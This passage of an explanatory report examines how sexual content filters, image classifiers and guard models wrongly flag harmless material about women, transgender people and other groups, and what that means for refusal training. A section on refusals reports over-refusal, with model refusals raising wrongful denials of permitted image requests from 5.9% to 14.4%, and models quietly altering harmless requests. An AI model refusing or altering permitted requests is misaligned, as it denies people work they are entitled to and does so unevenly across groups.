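# Unequal false-positive rates in sexual content filters and what they imply for refusal training

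## What sexual content filters do and how their errors are counted

A sexual content filter is an automated system that flags an image or a text as sexual so that somebody can block it, hide it or remove it from a dataset. Social platforms run these filters on posts, and AI companies run them on training data, users' requests and their models' outputs. The usual label for flagged material is NSFW, "not safe for work", which sometimes covers violence as well. Researchers have found that these filters wrongly flag harmless material more often when it shows or mentions some groups, above all women and transgender people.

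Developers also train generative models to refuse sexual requests on their own. To tell whether these models reproduce the filters' unequal errors or correct them, we need to define errors carefully, because the most visible numbers, such as how many posts a platform took down, can be misleading.

### From an item to a score to a flag

The crudest filter is a blocklist, which rejects any text containing a listed word, whatever the sentence means. Most filters use a classifier, a program trained on examples to give each item a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags any item that scores above it.

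*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examines three image classifiers that AI researchers use. NSFW-CNN is an image-recognition network that scores a picture in five categories, "sexy", "neutral", "porn", "hentai" (sexual Japanese-style cartoons) and "drawings", and flags it if the porn score exceeds 0.7. CLIP-classifier builds on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture's numbers are close to those of words that describe it. A small network turns the picture's numbers into a single score, again with a threshold of 0.7. CLIP-distance also uses CLIP but needs no further training. It compares the picture with 17 stored NSFW concepts, which its makers have not disclosed, and flags the picture if it is close enough to any of them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes this filter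 as its "safety checker" and shows the user a black image in place of any picture the filter flags.

The operator's rule for turning scores into a flag matters as much as the scores. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a large collection of prompts and pictures from Stable Diffusion users, used an image classifier with nearly the same five categories, but added up the scores for hentai, sexual and porn and flagged any sum above 0.5. This rule would flag a picture with 0.3 for porn and 0.4 for sexual, which would pass under the NSFW-CNN rule. For the prompts, *DiffusionDB* used a text classifier and took the higher of the probabilities that the text was toxic and that it was sexually explicit.

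Commercial filters often report a word instead of a number. Google's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* documents a tool that rates how likely an image is to fit each of five labels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Two of the labels concern sex: "adult", and "racy", the vendor's term for suggestive but not explicit material, such as sheer or scant clothing. The customer decides which rating triggers action. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a similar scheme for text written by its Gemini models. The filter sorts scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium and high), and the customer can choose to block text rated low or above, medium or above, or only high.

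A high score does not necessarily mean that content is very explicit. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for Gemini API developers, explains that the API's filter blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm is. A mild picture that closely resembles the sexual examples in a classifier's training data can therefore score higher than a more explicit one that does not.

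### Where filters sit

Filters act at four points, and a mistake costs something different at each.

Developers first use these filters to clean training data. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) call this "offline" filtering in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, developers can use a slower and more accurate model than they would run on live traffic. Leu and colleagues note that the makers of RedCaps, a dataset of captioned images, filtered it with NSFW-CNN. A false positive at this stage removes a harmless picture from the training data, and no user sees a rejection.

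Filters can also check the prompt and the output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system in which a language model first checks the user's request against policy. A separate monitor then inspects the text and any uploaded picture, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. Some developers use a guard model for these checks, which is a second model that only labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe.

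Using two filters together can catch more forbidden content than using either alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the previous version in its standard mode, in which prompts written to provoke violations of any kind yielded 685 forbidden images. The image check caught 87.3% of them, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. But each added filter can also block harmless requests. If two filters each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, with no overlap, together they would block 2%.

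The fourth point is the social platform, where filters scan posts and a flag can lead to removal or reduced visibility. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* restricts nudity but makes exceptions for protest, education and medicine, so the same bare chest may break the rule in one post and comply in another.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, and a false negative is an item that breaks the rules but that the filter misses. "Harmless" means allowed by the rules in force, so someone has to apply those rules to the items by hand before anyone can count errors.

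The central measure in what follows is the false-positive rate, or FPR:

FPR = flagged harmless items ÷ all harmless items

The false-negative rate is the share of rule-breaking items that a filter misses. Leu and colleagues measured only the FPR, using photographs they assumed to be free of NSFW content. They left out false negatives because reliable collections of NSFW images are lacking and because downloading and keeping such material raises ethical problems. Those reasons are understandable, but the FPR alone is not enough to judge a filter, since one that flags nothing has an FPR of zero.

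Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The invented figures below illustrate this tradeoff for a filter that screens 1,000 harmless posts and 100 sexual ones.

| Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | FPR | Sexual posts missed | False-negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2% | 40 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1% | 20 | 20% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 5 | 5% | 66% |

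Researchers often fix one error rate and measure the other. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), which tests ways to catch unsafe prompts early, sets one of its thresholds so that the detector flags at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts, a false-positive limit of 5%. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes the same trade-off between the two errors for a system that rewrites a flagged prompt internally instead of rejecting it. A user whose harmless prompt is flagged by that system still gets a picture, but it matches the request somewhat less closely.

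### Precision answers a different question

The last column of the table gives precision, the share of flags that are correct. Platforms often publish it, and readers easily mistake it for the complement of the FPR. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows how much the two can differ. About one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, but these mistakes were less than one in 1,000 of all items posted. The first figure divides the mistakes by removals, and the second divides them by posts. Since most posts presumably break no rule, the second figure is close to an FPR.

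Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of a group's items that are sexual under the rule. Take the filter in the table at a threshold of 0.7, and suppose a second group posts 1,000 harmless items but only 10 sexual ones. The filter catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000, so its precision is 44% for this group, against 89% for the first, even though the false-positive rate is 1% for both. Comparing precision between groups therefore doesn't show whether the filter treats their harmless posts equally.

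A filter can have low precision and also miss many NSFW items. *DiffusionDB* reports that annotators judged only 36% of the flagged prompts and 32% of the flagged images to be NSFW, and its adjusted estimate is that the image detector still missed about 70% of the NSFW images. These detectors date from 2022, and newer ones may do much better.

Public figures for current platforms are too coarse to show whether error rates differ between groups. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but it averages over all of Meta's policies and doesn't break the figures down by who posted. EU reporting rules, which the European Commission began to apply in July 2025, require platforms to disclose how accurate their automated moderation is.

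### Comparing two groups

An FPR gap is the disparity between two groups' false-positive rates, stated as either a difference or a ratio. If a filter flags 1% of one group's harmless posts and 3% of another's, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 3. The widest gap between women and men that Leu and colleagues measured was 18.53% against 0.66%, a difference of almost 18 points and a ratio of 28.

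The difference and the ratio between two groups' false-positive rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose an operator raises the threshold and the rates fall from 10% and 5% to 1% and 0.2%. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 0.8, while the ratio grows from 2 to 5. Fewer people in the worse-off group are wrongly flagged, but that group makes up a larger share of those who are. A customer who uses a different threshold from the one in a reported measurement will therefore get a different gap.

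### Why counts of removals mislead

Much of the public argument about biased moderation relies on how many posts each group has had deleted, but these counts also depend on how much each group posts. Suppose group A publishes 8,000 harmless posts and group B publishes 2,000. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% for both groups would wrongly remove 80 of A's posts and 20 of B's. Group A would bear four fifths of the errors even though the filter removes harmless posts from both groups at the same rate.

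If B's false-positive rate rises to 3%, B has 60 wrong removals, still fewer than A's 80, but a harmless post from B is three times as likely to be removed as one from A. Someone who looked only at the counts would wrongly conclude in both cases that A was treated worse.

Removal counts cannot show a gap in false-positive rates between groups unless we also know how many harmless posts each group published. The total number of posts is not a substitute, because it includes posts that break the rule. For example, if a filter removes 1% of every group's harmless posts, and half of one group's 2,000 posts break the rule, the filter might remove 900 of the violating posts and 10 of the harmless ones. The group would lose 910 posts, or 46% of its total, even though its false-positive rate is the same as everyone else's.

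Real counts behave the same way. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains the company's own estimate of wrongful removals, which rises whenever Meta removes more content, even if precision stays the same. A count is still useful because it measures how many mistakes affected people, but it cannot show whose harmless posts were more likely to be wrongly removed.

### Refusals and blocks

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that teaches a generative model which requests to decline. Over-refusal, which corresponds to a false positive, means declining a request that the developer's policy allows. If the model complies with a request that the policy forbids, the error is a missed refusal, which corresponds to a false negative.

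A model can refuse a request itself, or a separate filter can block the request or withhold the result, regardless of what the model would have done. According to Google's documentation, its content filters act as a barrier and do not directly influence the model's behavior. When a filter blocks something in the Gemini API, the developer receives an error code and no answer, whereas a model that declines writes its refusal as ordinary text. Google has also switched the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing the model's "inherent safety". For developers who keep that default, much of how borderline sexual content is handled now depends on the trained model.

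Users often cannot tell a refusal from a block. François and colleagues point out that many chatbots cover a block with a stock apology that reads as if the model wrote it. Vendors' terminology adds to the confusion. OpenAI, for example, uses the term "upstream refusals" for checks that run before a request reaches the image model, which are blocks by this report's definitions.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an image generator on prompts from people hired to get around its safeguards. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, the system wrongly blocked 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised this to 14.4%, while the share of tests without forbidden output rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%. Most of the full system's wrongful denials therefore appeared only once the model could refuse. The test covered all policies, not just sexual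 content, and its permitted requests were probably closer to violating policy than everyday ones are, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

A model can also change a request instead of refusing it or blocking the image. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture, and 6.7% of its images in the adversarial test broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. If a model did this to a harmless request, for example by covering up a swimmer whom the user had described in a bikini, a count of refusals would not include the error.

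To test what a model has inherited from filters, a tester has to switch the filters off, or at least identify their blocks, and compare how the model responds to allowed requests that differ only in the group they mention. The model has inherited the filters' unequal errors if it wrongly refuses more requests about the groups that the filters wrongly flag more often. It has corrected those errors to the extent that its gap between groups is smaller than the filters' gap on comparable material.

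## Tests of image classifiers on harmless pictures

Comparing false-positive rates between groups requires many harmless pictures with labels describing the people in them. Leu and colleagues used pictures from two existing collections. The first, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), holds about 3 million captioned pictures that a program gathered from the web. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues paid crowd workers to label the people in 18,889 of these pictures by perceived gender, skin tone, age and activity, and released the labels as PHASE. The second collection, MSCOCO, has similar labels for gender and skin tone but not age.

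The labels in PHASE are based on how three workers perceived each person. In the larger part of the set, all three agreed on gender 92.5% of the time, but they agreed on whether the skin was lighter or darker only 80% of the time. For gender, the workers could choose only "man", "woman" or "unsure", so tests that use PHASE cannot measure how often a classifier wrongly flags transgender people.

Leu and colleagues kept only the pictures in which everyone had the same label. For the gender comparison, this left 11,106 pictures from GCC and 11,628 from MSCOCO, about two thirds of which showed men. They ran the three classifiers (NSFW-CNN, CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance, which is Stable Diffusion's safety checker) without retraining them.

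The control set was 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection without any people. CLIP-classifier flagged one of these, NSFW-CNN 10 and the safety checker 131. Of the GCC pictures, all of which show people, CLIP-classifier flagged 834 (7.5%), NSFW-CNN 68 and the safety checker 520. Almost all of CLIP-classifier's false positives were therefore pictures of people.

Developers still use PASS to check for false positives. *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a child-safety filter, reports that all the models it tested correctly passed about 99% of a PASS sample of the same size. *KidsNanny* treats this result as uninformative and uses another benchmark for its main comparison. That judgment seems right, since CLIP-classifier would have scored 99.99% on the same kind of test.

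### Women and men

All three classifiers flagged women more often than men on both photo sets, but the size of the gap varied enormously.

| Classifier | Photo set | FPR, women | FPR, men | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.25% | 0.21% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| NSFW-CNN | MSCOCO | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| CLIP-classifier | GCC | 18.53% | 0.66% | 17.9 | 28 |
| CLIP-classifier | MSCOCO | 5.12% | 0.80% | 4.3 | 6.4 |
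| Safety checker | GCC | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Safety checker | MSCOCO | 1.25% | 1.24% | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The safety checker's gap on GCC is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size. There is almost no gap on MSCOCO, where the checker flagged 45 of 3,611 pictures of women and 99 of 8,017 pictures of men. In this study, the bias of Stable Diffusion's filter against women therefore depended on which photographs were used.

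The figures for the most striking result, CLIP-classifier on GCC, are slightly inconsistent. The rates for women and men work out to about 795 flagged pictures, but the paper reports 834. Even if the other 39 all showed men, the men's rate would rise only to about 1.2%, and the women's rate would still be 15 times as high.

Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Far fewer men were flagged. Leu and colleagues noticed that many of these men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming, but did not count them, so this pattern still needs to be tested.

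### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. On GCC the rates were 8.4% for lighter skin and 1.9% for darker skin with CLIP-classifier, 5.2% and 1.6% with the safety checker, and 0.7% and 0.1% with NSFW-CNN. The gaps on MSCOCO were smaller but in the same direction.

GCC had 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1,048 of darker-skinned people. The rates for darker-skinned people are therefore less certain, though the difference in group size does not bias them. For that group, NSFW-CNN's 0.1% represents one flagged picture and the safety checker's 1.6% represents 17. The safety checker would have flagged about 54 at its rate for lighter-skinned people, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between its two rates.

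More seriously, the study did not separate skin tone from gender. Garcia and colleagues found that women made up about 22% of the people labeled Black in PHASE, but up to 38% of those labeled White. If CLIP-classifier had ignored skin tone and flagged women and men at the rates in the table, it would still have flagged roughly 7.5% of the White group and 4.7% of the Black group. This calculation is rough because the labels record ethnicity rather than skin tone and count people rather than pictures, but it suggests that a good part of CLIP-classifier's skin-tone gap could be due to its gender gap.

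The same explanation does not work for the safety checker, whose results differed little between women and men. Its skin-tone gap was larger than its gender gap on both photo sets, although Leu and colleagues conclude that gender is the stronger signal overall.

For age, they had labels only for GCC:

| Classifier | Child (0–14) | Young (15–29) | Adult (30–64) | Senior (65+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
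| NSFW-CNN | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| Safety checker | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

According to the paper's table, NSFW-CNN and the safety checker flagged pictures of children at the highest rate, while CLIP-classifier flagged young adults at the highest rate. The paper's text conflicts with the table, listing CLIP-classifier as one of the two that flagged children most. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies undressed or in diapers. The youngest and oldest groups are small (745 children and 223 seniors), so NSFW-CNN's rate for children reflects only eight flagged pictures.

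### Which part of the picture raised the score

To find out what the classifiers were reacting to, Leu and colleagues made heatmaps, which color the parts of a picture that most influenced its score. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which calculates each part's influence from the network's internal signals. For the other two classifiers they used RISE, which hides random patches of a picture and measures how the score changes.

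The heatmaps for CLIP-classifier centered on the face in almost every wrongly flagged picture. One of these pictures showed a woman next to a man who was wearing much less, and the classifier's score came mainly from the woman's face. NSFW-CNN also reacted to women's faces, as well as to hands and people eating. The researchers could not tell whether it associated open mouths with sex or reacted to close-ups with a lot of visible skin.

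Faces had less effect on the safety checker, which seemed to respond to shapes. It flagged sausages, bananas and donuts, and the heatmap for the donut was concentrated on the hole. In pictures of people eating, it responded more to the food than to the mouth. The other two classifiers flagged none of the pictures that contained only food. The safety checker's errors on food don't depend on the gender of anyone in the picture, so they add about equally to both groups' false-positive rates and pull the ratio between them toward 1.

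The evidence on faces is weaker than it may look. Taking the rates by gender at face value, about 94% of the GCC pictures that CLIP-classifier flagged showed women, so heatmaps of flagged pictures would mostly highlight women whatever the cause. The picture with both a woman and a man avoids this problem because the classifier could have reacted to either, but it is only one picture. The researchers did not report how often the heatmaps highlighted women's faces and how often they highlighted men's across all the pictures that contained both.

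### Whether the pictures were harmless and comparable

Leu and colleagues assumed that every photograph was harmless. That is fairly safe for MSCOCO but riskier for GCC, whose makers collected it automatically and relied on a filter to remove pornography. The filter may have let suggestive pictures through, and if more of those show women than men, some of the supposed false positives are correct flags.

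Suppose that every sexual picture in GCC shows a woman and that the classifier flags all of them. Even in this extreme case, about 730 of the 4,037 pictures of women (18%) would have to be sexual to explain CLIP-classifier's gap, which is hard to believe of an already filtered collection. But about 60 (1.5%) would be enough to explain the safety checker's gap, and about 40 (1%) would explain NSFW-CNN's. Sexual pictures could therefore explain little of the largest gap, but part or all of the two smaller ones. This explanation is less likely for NSFW-CNN, because it also flagged women more often on MSCOCO.

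Another difficulty is that the women and men were doing different things. Garcia and colleagues report that 42.8% of the women in PHASE were posing, against 21% of the men, and that 5.1% of the women were doing sports, against 26.9% of the men. If a classifier flagged only people who were posing, and flagged posing women and men at the same rate, women's false-positive rate would be about twice men's. Pose could account for the safety checker's ratio of 1.3 on GCC, but it could not by itself account for a ratio of 28.

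Clothing might explain more of the gap. PHASE has no labels for clothing, so nobody can use it to compare women and men in GCC who wear equally little. Even if clothing did explain the gap, the filter would still remove more harmless pictures of women than of men, but developers would have to train the classifier to handle swimwear and underwear better, rather than faces.

### Pairs of similar pictures

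For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photos through moderation tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other companies. They tried to hold clothing constant by comparing pictures in pairs. Microsoft's tool classified a picture of two women in underwear as racy, with a score of 96%, and a picture of two men in underwear as not racy, with a score of 14%.

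With such a pair, nobody has to decide whether underwear is racy. Abeba Birhane, who studies image datasets and was interviewed by the reporters, doubts that anyone could define the term in a way everybody accepts. But any rule about scant clothing that ignores gender should cover both pictures or neither, so the two scores are hard to reconcile with one. Results from a large unmatched sample like GCC, however, always depend on what counts as harmless.

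The two pictures still showed different people, and they may have differed in pose, lighting or framing. Mauro removed most of these differences by using himself as the subject. *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm — and Avoiding AI Hype*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, dates this test to January 2023. Microsoft's tool gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested and in long pants. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and it was 99% when he held the bra next to him.

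Putting on a bra covers skin, so the tool can't have been responding simply to how much skin was visible. It can't have been responding only to a woman's face or body either, because the picture contained neither. The test isolates the effect of a garment. Since women wear bras far more often than men do, a tool that reacts to bras will wrongly flag more women even if nothing else about them affects its output. CLIP-classifier's heatmaps focus on faces, which suggests a different mechanism, and two separately trained classifiers need not share one.

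The reporters also tested medical and pregnancy pictures. Google's tool gave its highest raciness rating to a US National Cancer Institute photo demonstrating a breast examination. Microsoft's tool classified the photo as sexually explicit with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labeled it as explicit nudity. Google's tool rated a picture of a pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy, and Microsoft's scored it 90% for sexually suggestive content. Whether each of these results is a false positive depends partly on the customer. Amazon replied that its service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and doesn't judge whether a picture is appropriate. A picture of an examination may well contain nudity, but calling the examination sexual is much harder to defend.

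The article does not give a rate. It reports scores for fewer than ten of the hundreds of pictures, and readers cannot tell how the reporters chose them or how many pairs went the other way. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that the company's initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women, but the Guardian quotes no figures to support this. Her statement and the 96% score could both be accurate, because one lopsided pair can occur even if the rates are equal over thousands of pictures. Finding out whether the rates differ would take a few hundred pairs, chosen before anyone has seen a score.

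The view counts on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, are even weaker evidence. In May 2021 Mauro published a post there with a picture of two women in tube tops. It got 29 views in an hour, while his posts usually got about 1,000. The same text with another picture got 849 views. In a second trial, the picture of women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the picture of men got 655.

Deliberate suppression would explain these large differences, but they could also come from who happened to be online and how the first few viewers reacted. Two trials cannot rule that out. LinkedIn did not say in its reply whether it ranks posts by raciness scores.

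### When everybody is naked

Comparing nudes in paintings and art photographs is another way to rule out differences in clothing. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three other classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. These were NudeNet, a popular open tool; OpenNSFW2, a version of a model from Yahoo; and Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble released. The researchers counted all artistic nudity as safe. Many people and some platforms would disagree, but the assumption applies to male and female nudes alike.

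| Classifier | FPR, female nudes | FPR, male nudes | Pornographic images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 5.3% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 27.8% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male nudes, by ratios of 1.5 and 1.7. OpenNSFW2 did not flag female nudes more often overall, and it flagged male nudes more often in 19th-century art (55.7% against 45.5% for works from 1800 to 1850). These gaps are much smaller than CLIP-classifier's on ordinary photographs. We would expect smaller gaps among nudes if clothing caused much of the gap in photographs, but the comparison is only suggestive because the classifiers differ and paintings differ from photographs.

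Riccio and colleagues also measured misses, which Leu and colleagues did not, using 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. Private Detector had the lowest false-positive rate on art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was just more lenient. NudeNet did better than OpenNSFW2 on both measures. It wrongly flagged 8% of the art, compared with 36% for OpenNSFW2, and missed slightly less pornography. A classifier with a higher false-positive rate therefore does not always catch more pornography. Riccio and colleagues did not break the misses down by gender, so we cannot tell whether the classifiers were stricter toward women in general or only less accurate about them.

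All three classifiers agreed in flagging 81 of the WikiArt pieces, and 75 of these (93%) included a female body. The collection holds about four times as many female nudes as male ones, so the 93% is weaker evidence of bias than it would be in a balanced collection. Zinaida Serebriakova painted 11 of the 81, although the collection has only 53 of her works. It has 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, and only three of them are among the 81. With so few works, one artist's style can shift the figure for a whole gender.

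The researchers also tested a harder set of 143 contemporary artworks that social platforms had removed. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of these. After retraining on art and pornography, all three passed only about 60% of the removed works. A CLIP model that compared each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn" passed 84.7% of the artworks and still caught 82.8% of the pornography. No figures by gender exist for this approach.

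### Pictures that a generator made

Garcia and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion's safety checker a year before the larger study. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 4,614 GCC captions as prompts, generated one picture from each, and recorded which pictures the checker flagged. Captions of photos in which the only people were women made up 35% of the prompts but produced 52% of the flagged pictures.

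These percentages are based on very few pictures. The paper mentions 36 flagged pictures, but its percentages fit a total of 31, of which 16 came from captions of photos of women. If there were no gap, one would expect about 11, and the five extra could be due to chance.

Another problem is that the generator may have made more sexual pictures from the captions about women, in which case the checker flagged them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot separate the two explanations. A larger sample would not help, because somebody would have to check the generated pictures by hand.

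The same difficulty affects *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of how image generators depict people described in prompts as attractive or unattractive. It uses an NSFW detector from 2018 to measure how much the generated images sexualize women, and notes, citing the Guardian reporters, that such detectors may flag more images of women than of men. Any difference it finds between women and men could therefore come from the generator or from the detector.

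### Newer tests and multimodal moderators

For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used 158 search terms for unsafe content to collect about 10,000 usable images, half of them real and half AI-generated. Three of the researchers labeled each image safe or unsafe by hand. Their agreement was only moderate even though they applied the same written definitions, which shows that calling an image "harmless" is a judgment. The benchmark's sexual content section has 683 unsafe and 371 safe images, according to *KidsNanny*, which reused it.

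Qu and colleagues did not label the gender of the people in their images. They sorted the false positives of Stable Diffusion's safety checker, NudeNet and another CLIP-based classifier into clusters of similar images and printed the most central image of each. They did not describe the clusters or count the women and men in them, so the clusters are not evidence for or against a gender gap in false-positive rates. Labeling the people in the 371 safe images would allow a comparison, and the images are well suited to it because a search for sexual terms brings up the borderline pictures that filters get wrong. However, a sample that small could reveal only a large gap.

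Their study also compared these classifiers with vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take a picture and a written instruction and answer in words. OpenAI's GPT-4V, now long outdated, did best on sexual images. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe images caught, was 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the safety checker and 0.62 for NudeNet.

For anyone using such a model as a filter, the wording of the instruction matters, because GPT-4V's score across all categories ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 as the researchers changed it. The handling of refusals also matters, because the researchers counted each one as a verdict of "unsafe". In this setup, a model that is too quick to refuse questions about pictures of women would wrongly flag more of them.

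Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, had vision-language models make moderation decisions, with written reasons, about the PHASE-labeled GCC photos, and compared the false-positive rates for women and men. The models differed a lot in how strict they were. Two removed more pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Models that reasoned before they answered did not reliably have smaller gaps between women and men, though reviewers can check their written reasons.

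If GCC's pictures of women were more sexual than its pictures of men, every competent moderator should remove more of them, but two of these models removed more pictures of men. That makes it harder to blame the gaps in the older findings on the photographs alone. The evidence is not conclusive, because NSFW can also cover violence, and a model may have removed some pictures of men for reasons unrelated to sex.

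The gap against women varies between classifiers. It was very large in one classifier from the early 2020s and small or absent in others of that period. By 2026, some models had a gap against women and others had one against men. A company that replaces an old classifier with a vision-language model may shrink the gap, keep it or reverse it, and can only find out which by measuring.

Older detectors are still in use, however. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (November 2026), a paper on keeping unwanted content out of generated images, calls NudeNet a legacy detector but still reports results with it. The paper sets the threshold at 0.8, above the default, to offset NudeNet's many false positives. This should reduce the number of women wrongly flagged, but not necessarily the ratio of wrongly flagged women to wrongly flagged men.

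The evidence on the commercial services is old. Microsoft changed its public demonstration page in the summer of 2021, after the reporters raised the problem, so that testing a picture required an account and some code rather than a few clicks. Google said in 2023 that it was still improving its classifiers. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of The Guardian's paired tests on the versions these companies sell today.

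## Tests of text filters and guard models on mentions of identity

The best-studied text blocklist is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which developers used to clean C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. C4 is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train language models such as T5. The list originally kept rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a match removed only one suggestion. C4's developers discarded every page that contained even one listed word, and the list includes "sex".

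### What the C4 blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages, cutting the total from 395 million to 365 million, and 21% of the text, from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

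The researchers took 100,000 pages that the list had removed and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, so not all of the other 69% were removed by mistake.

To see which groups lost the most, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each mention and removal. In this setting PMI comes down to a comparison of two removal rates:

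PMI = log (share of pages with the mention that the list removed ÷ share of all pages that the list removed)

A PMI of zero means the list removed pages with the mention at the average rate, about 8%. Mentions of sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest PMI, above mentions of racial and ethnic groups.

A high removal rate could be justified if most of the removed pages were pornographic, so the researchers read a sample. Of the sampled pages that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were non-offensive or non-sexual, as were 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating and were probably removed because the list includes the word "sex". The percentages are rough, since they appear to come from samples of 50 pages per word. They also estimate the list's precision rather than its false-positive rate.

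The list also removed pages in some dialects more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on tweets to assign each page to its most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Part of this gap may come from the way dialect was measured. The model classifies pages by their vocabulary, and the blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, so the same word can cause a page to be both classified as African American English and removed.

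The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary, which its developers built from the filtered text. T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex". Some later datasets begin with a different kind of filter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first step that checks only a page's web address, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. A news article about same-sex marriage would probably pass that step.

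### Seven systems on the same sentences

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested the C4 list again, along with three other data filters and three guard models. They took sentences from about 100,000 English pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive that was also the source of C4. They identified mentions of gender by matching words and by looking up named people in the database Wikidata, so a sentence that names a male politician can count as mentioning a man.

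Two of the filters are word lists: the C4 list, which the paper calls Shutterstock, and Hatebase, a list of slurs. The other two are classifiers: Dolma's filter, which detects toxic comments, and HateBERT, trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guard models are Meta's Llama Guard 3, the research model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard can also label text "controversial". The researchers counted that label as unsafe, so a customer who lets controversial text through would see lower rates.

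The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |
| C4 list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Hatebase | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
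| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three guard models and the C4 list flagged mentions of women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men, and mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The three filters aimed at slurs and toxicity showed little or no gap against either group, and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. The gaps therefore seem to have more to do with sexual vocabulary than with insults.

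The results for non-binary people are less consistent. The paper's text says that all three guard models were more sensitive to mentions of non-binary people than to mentions of men, but its table shows this only for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard flagged 52.9% of mentions of non-binary people, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.9% and MD-Judge flagged 23.8%, both below their rates for men.

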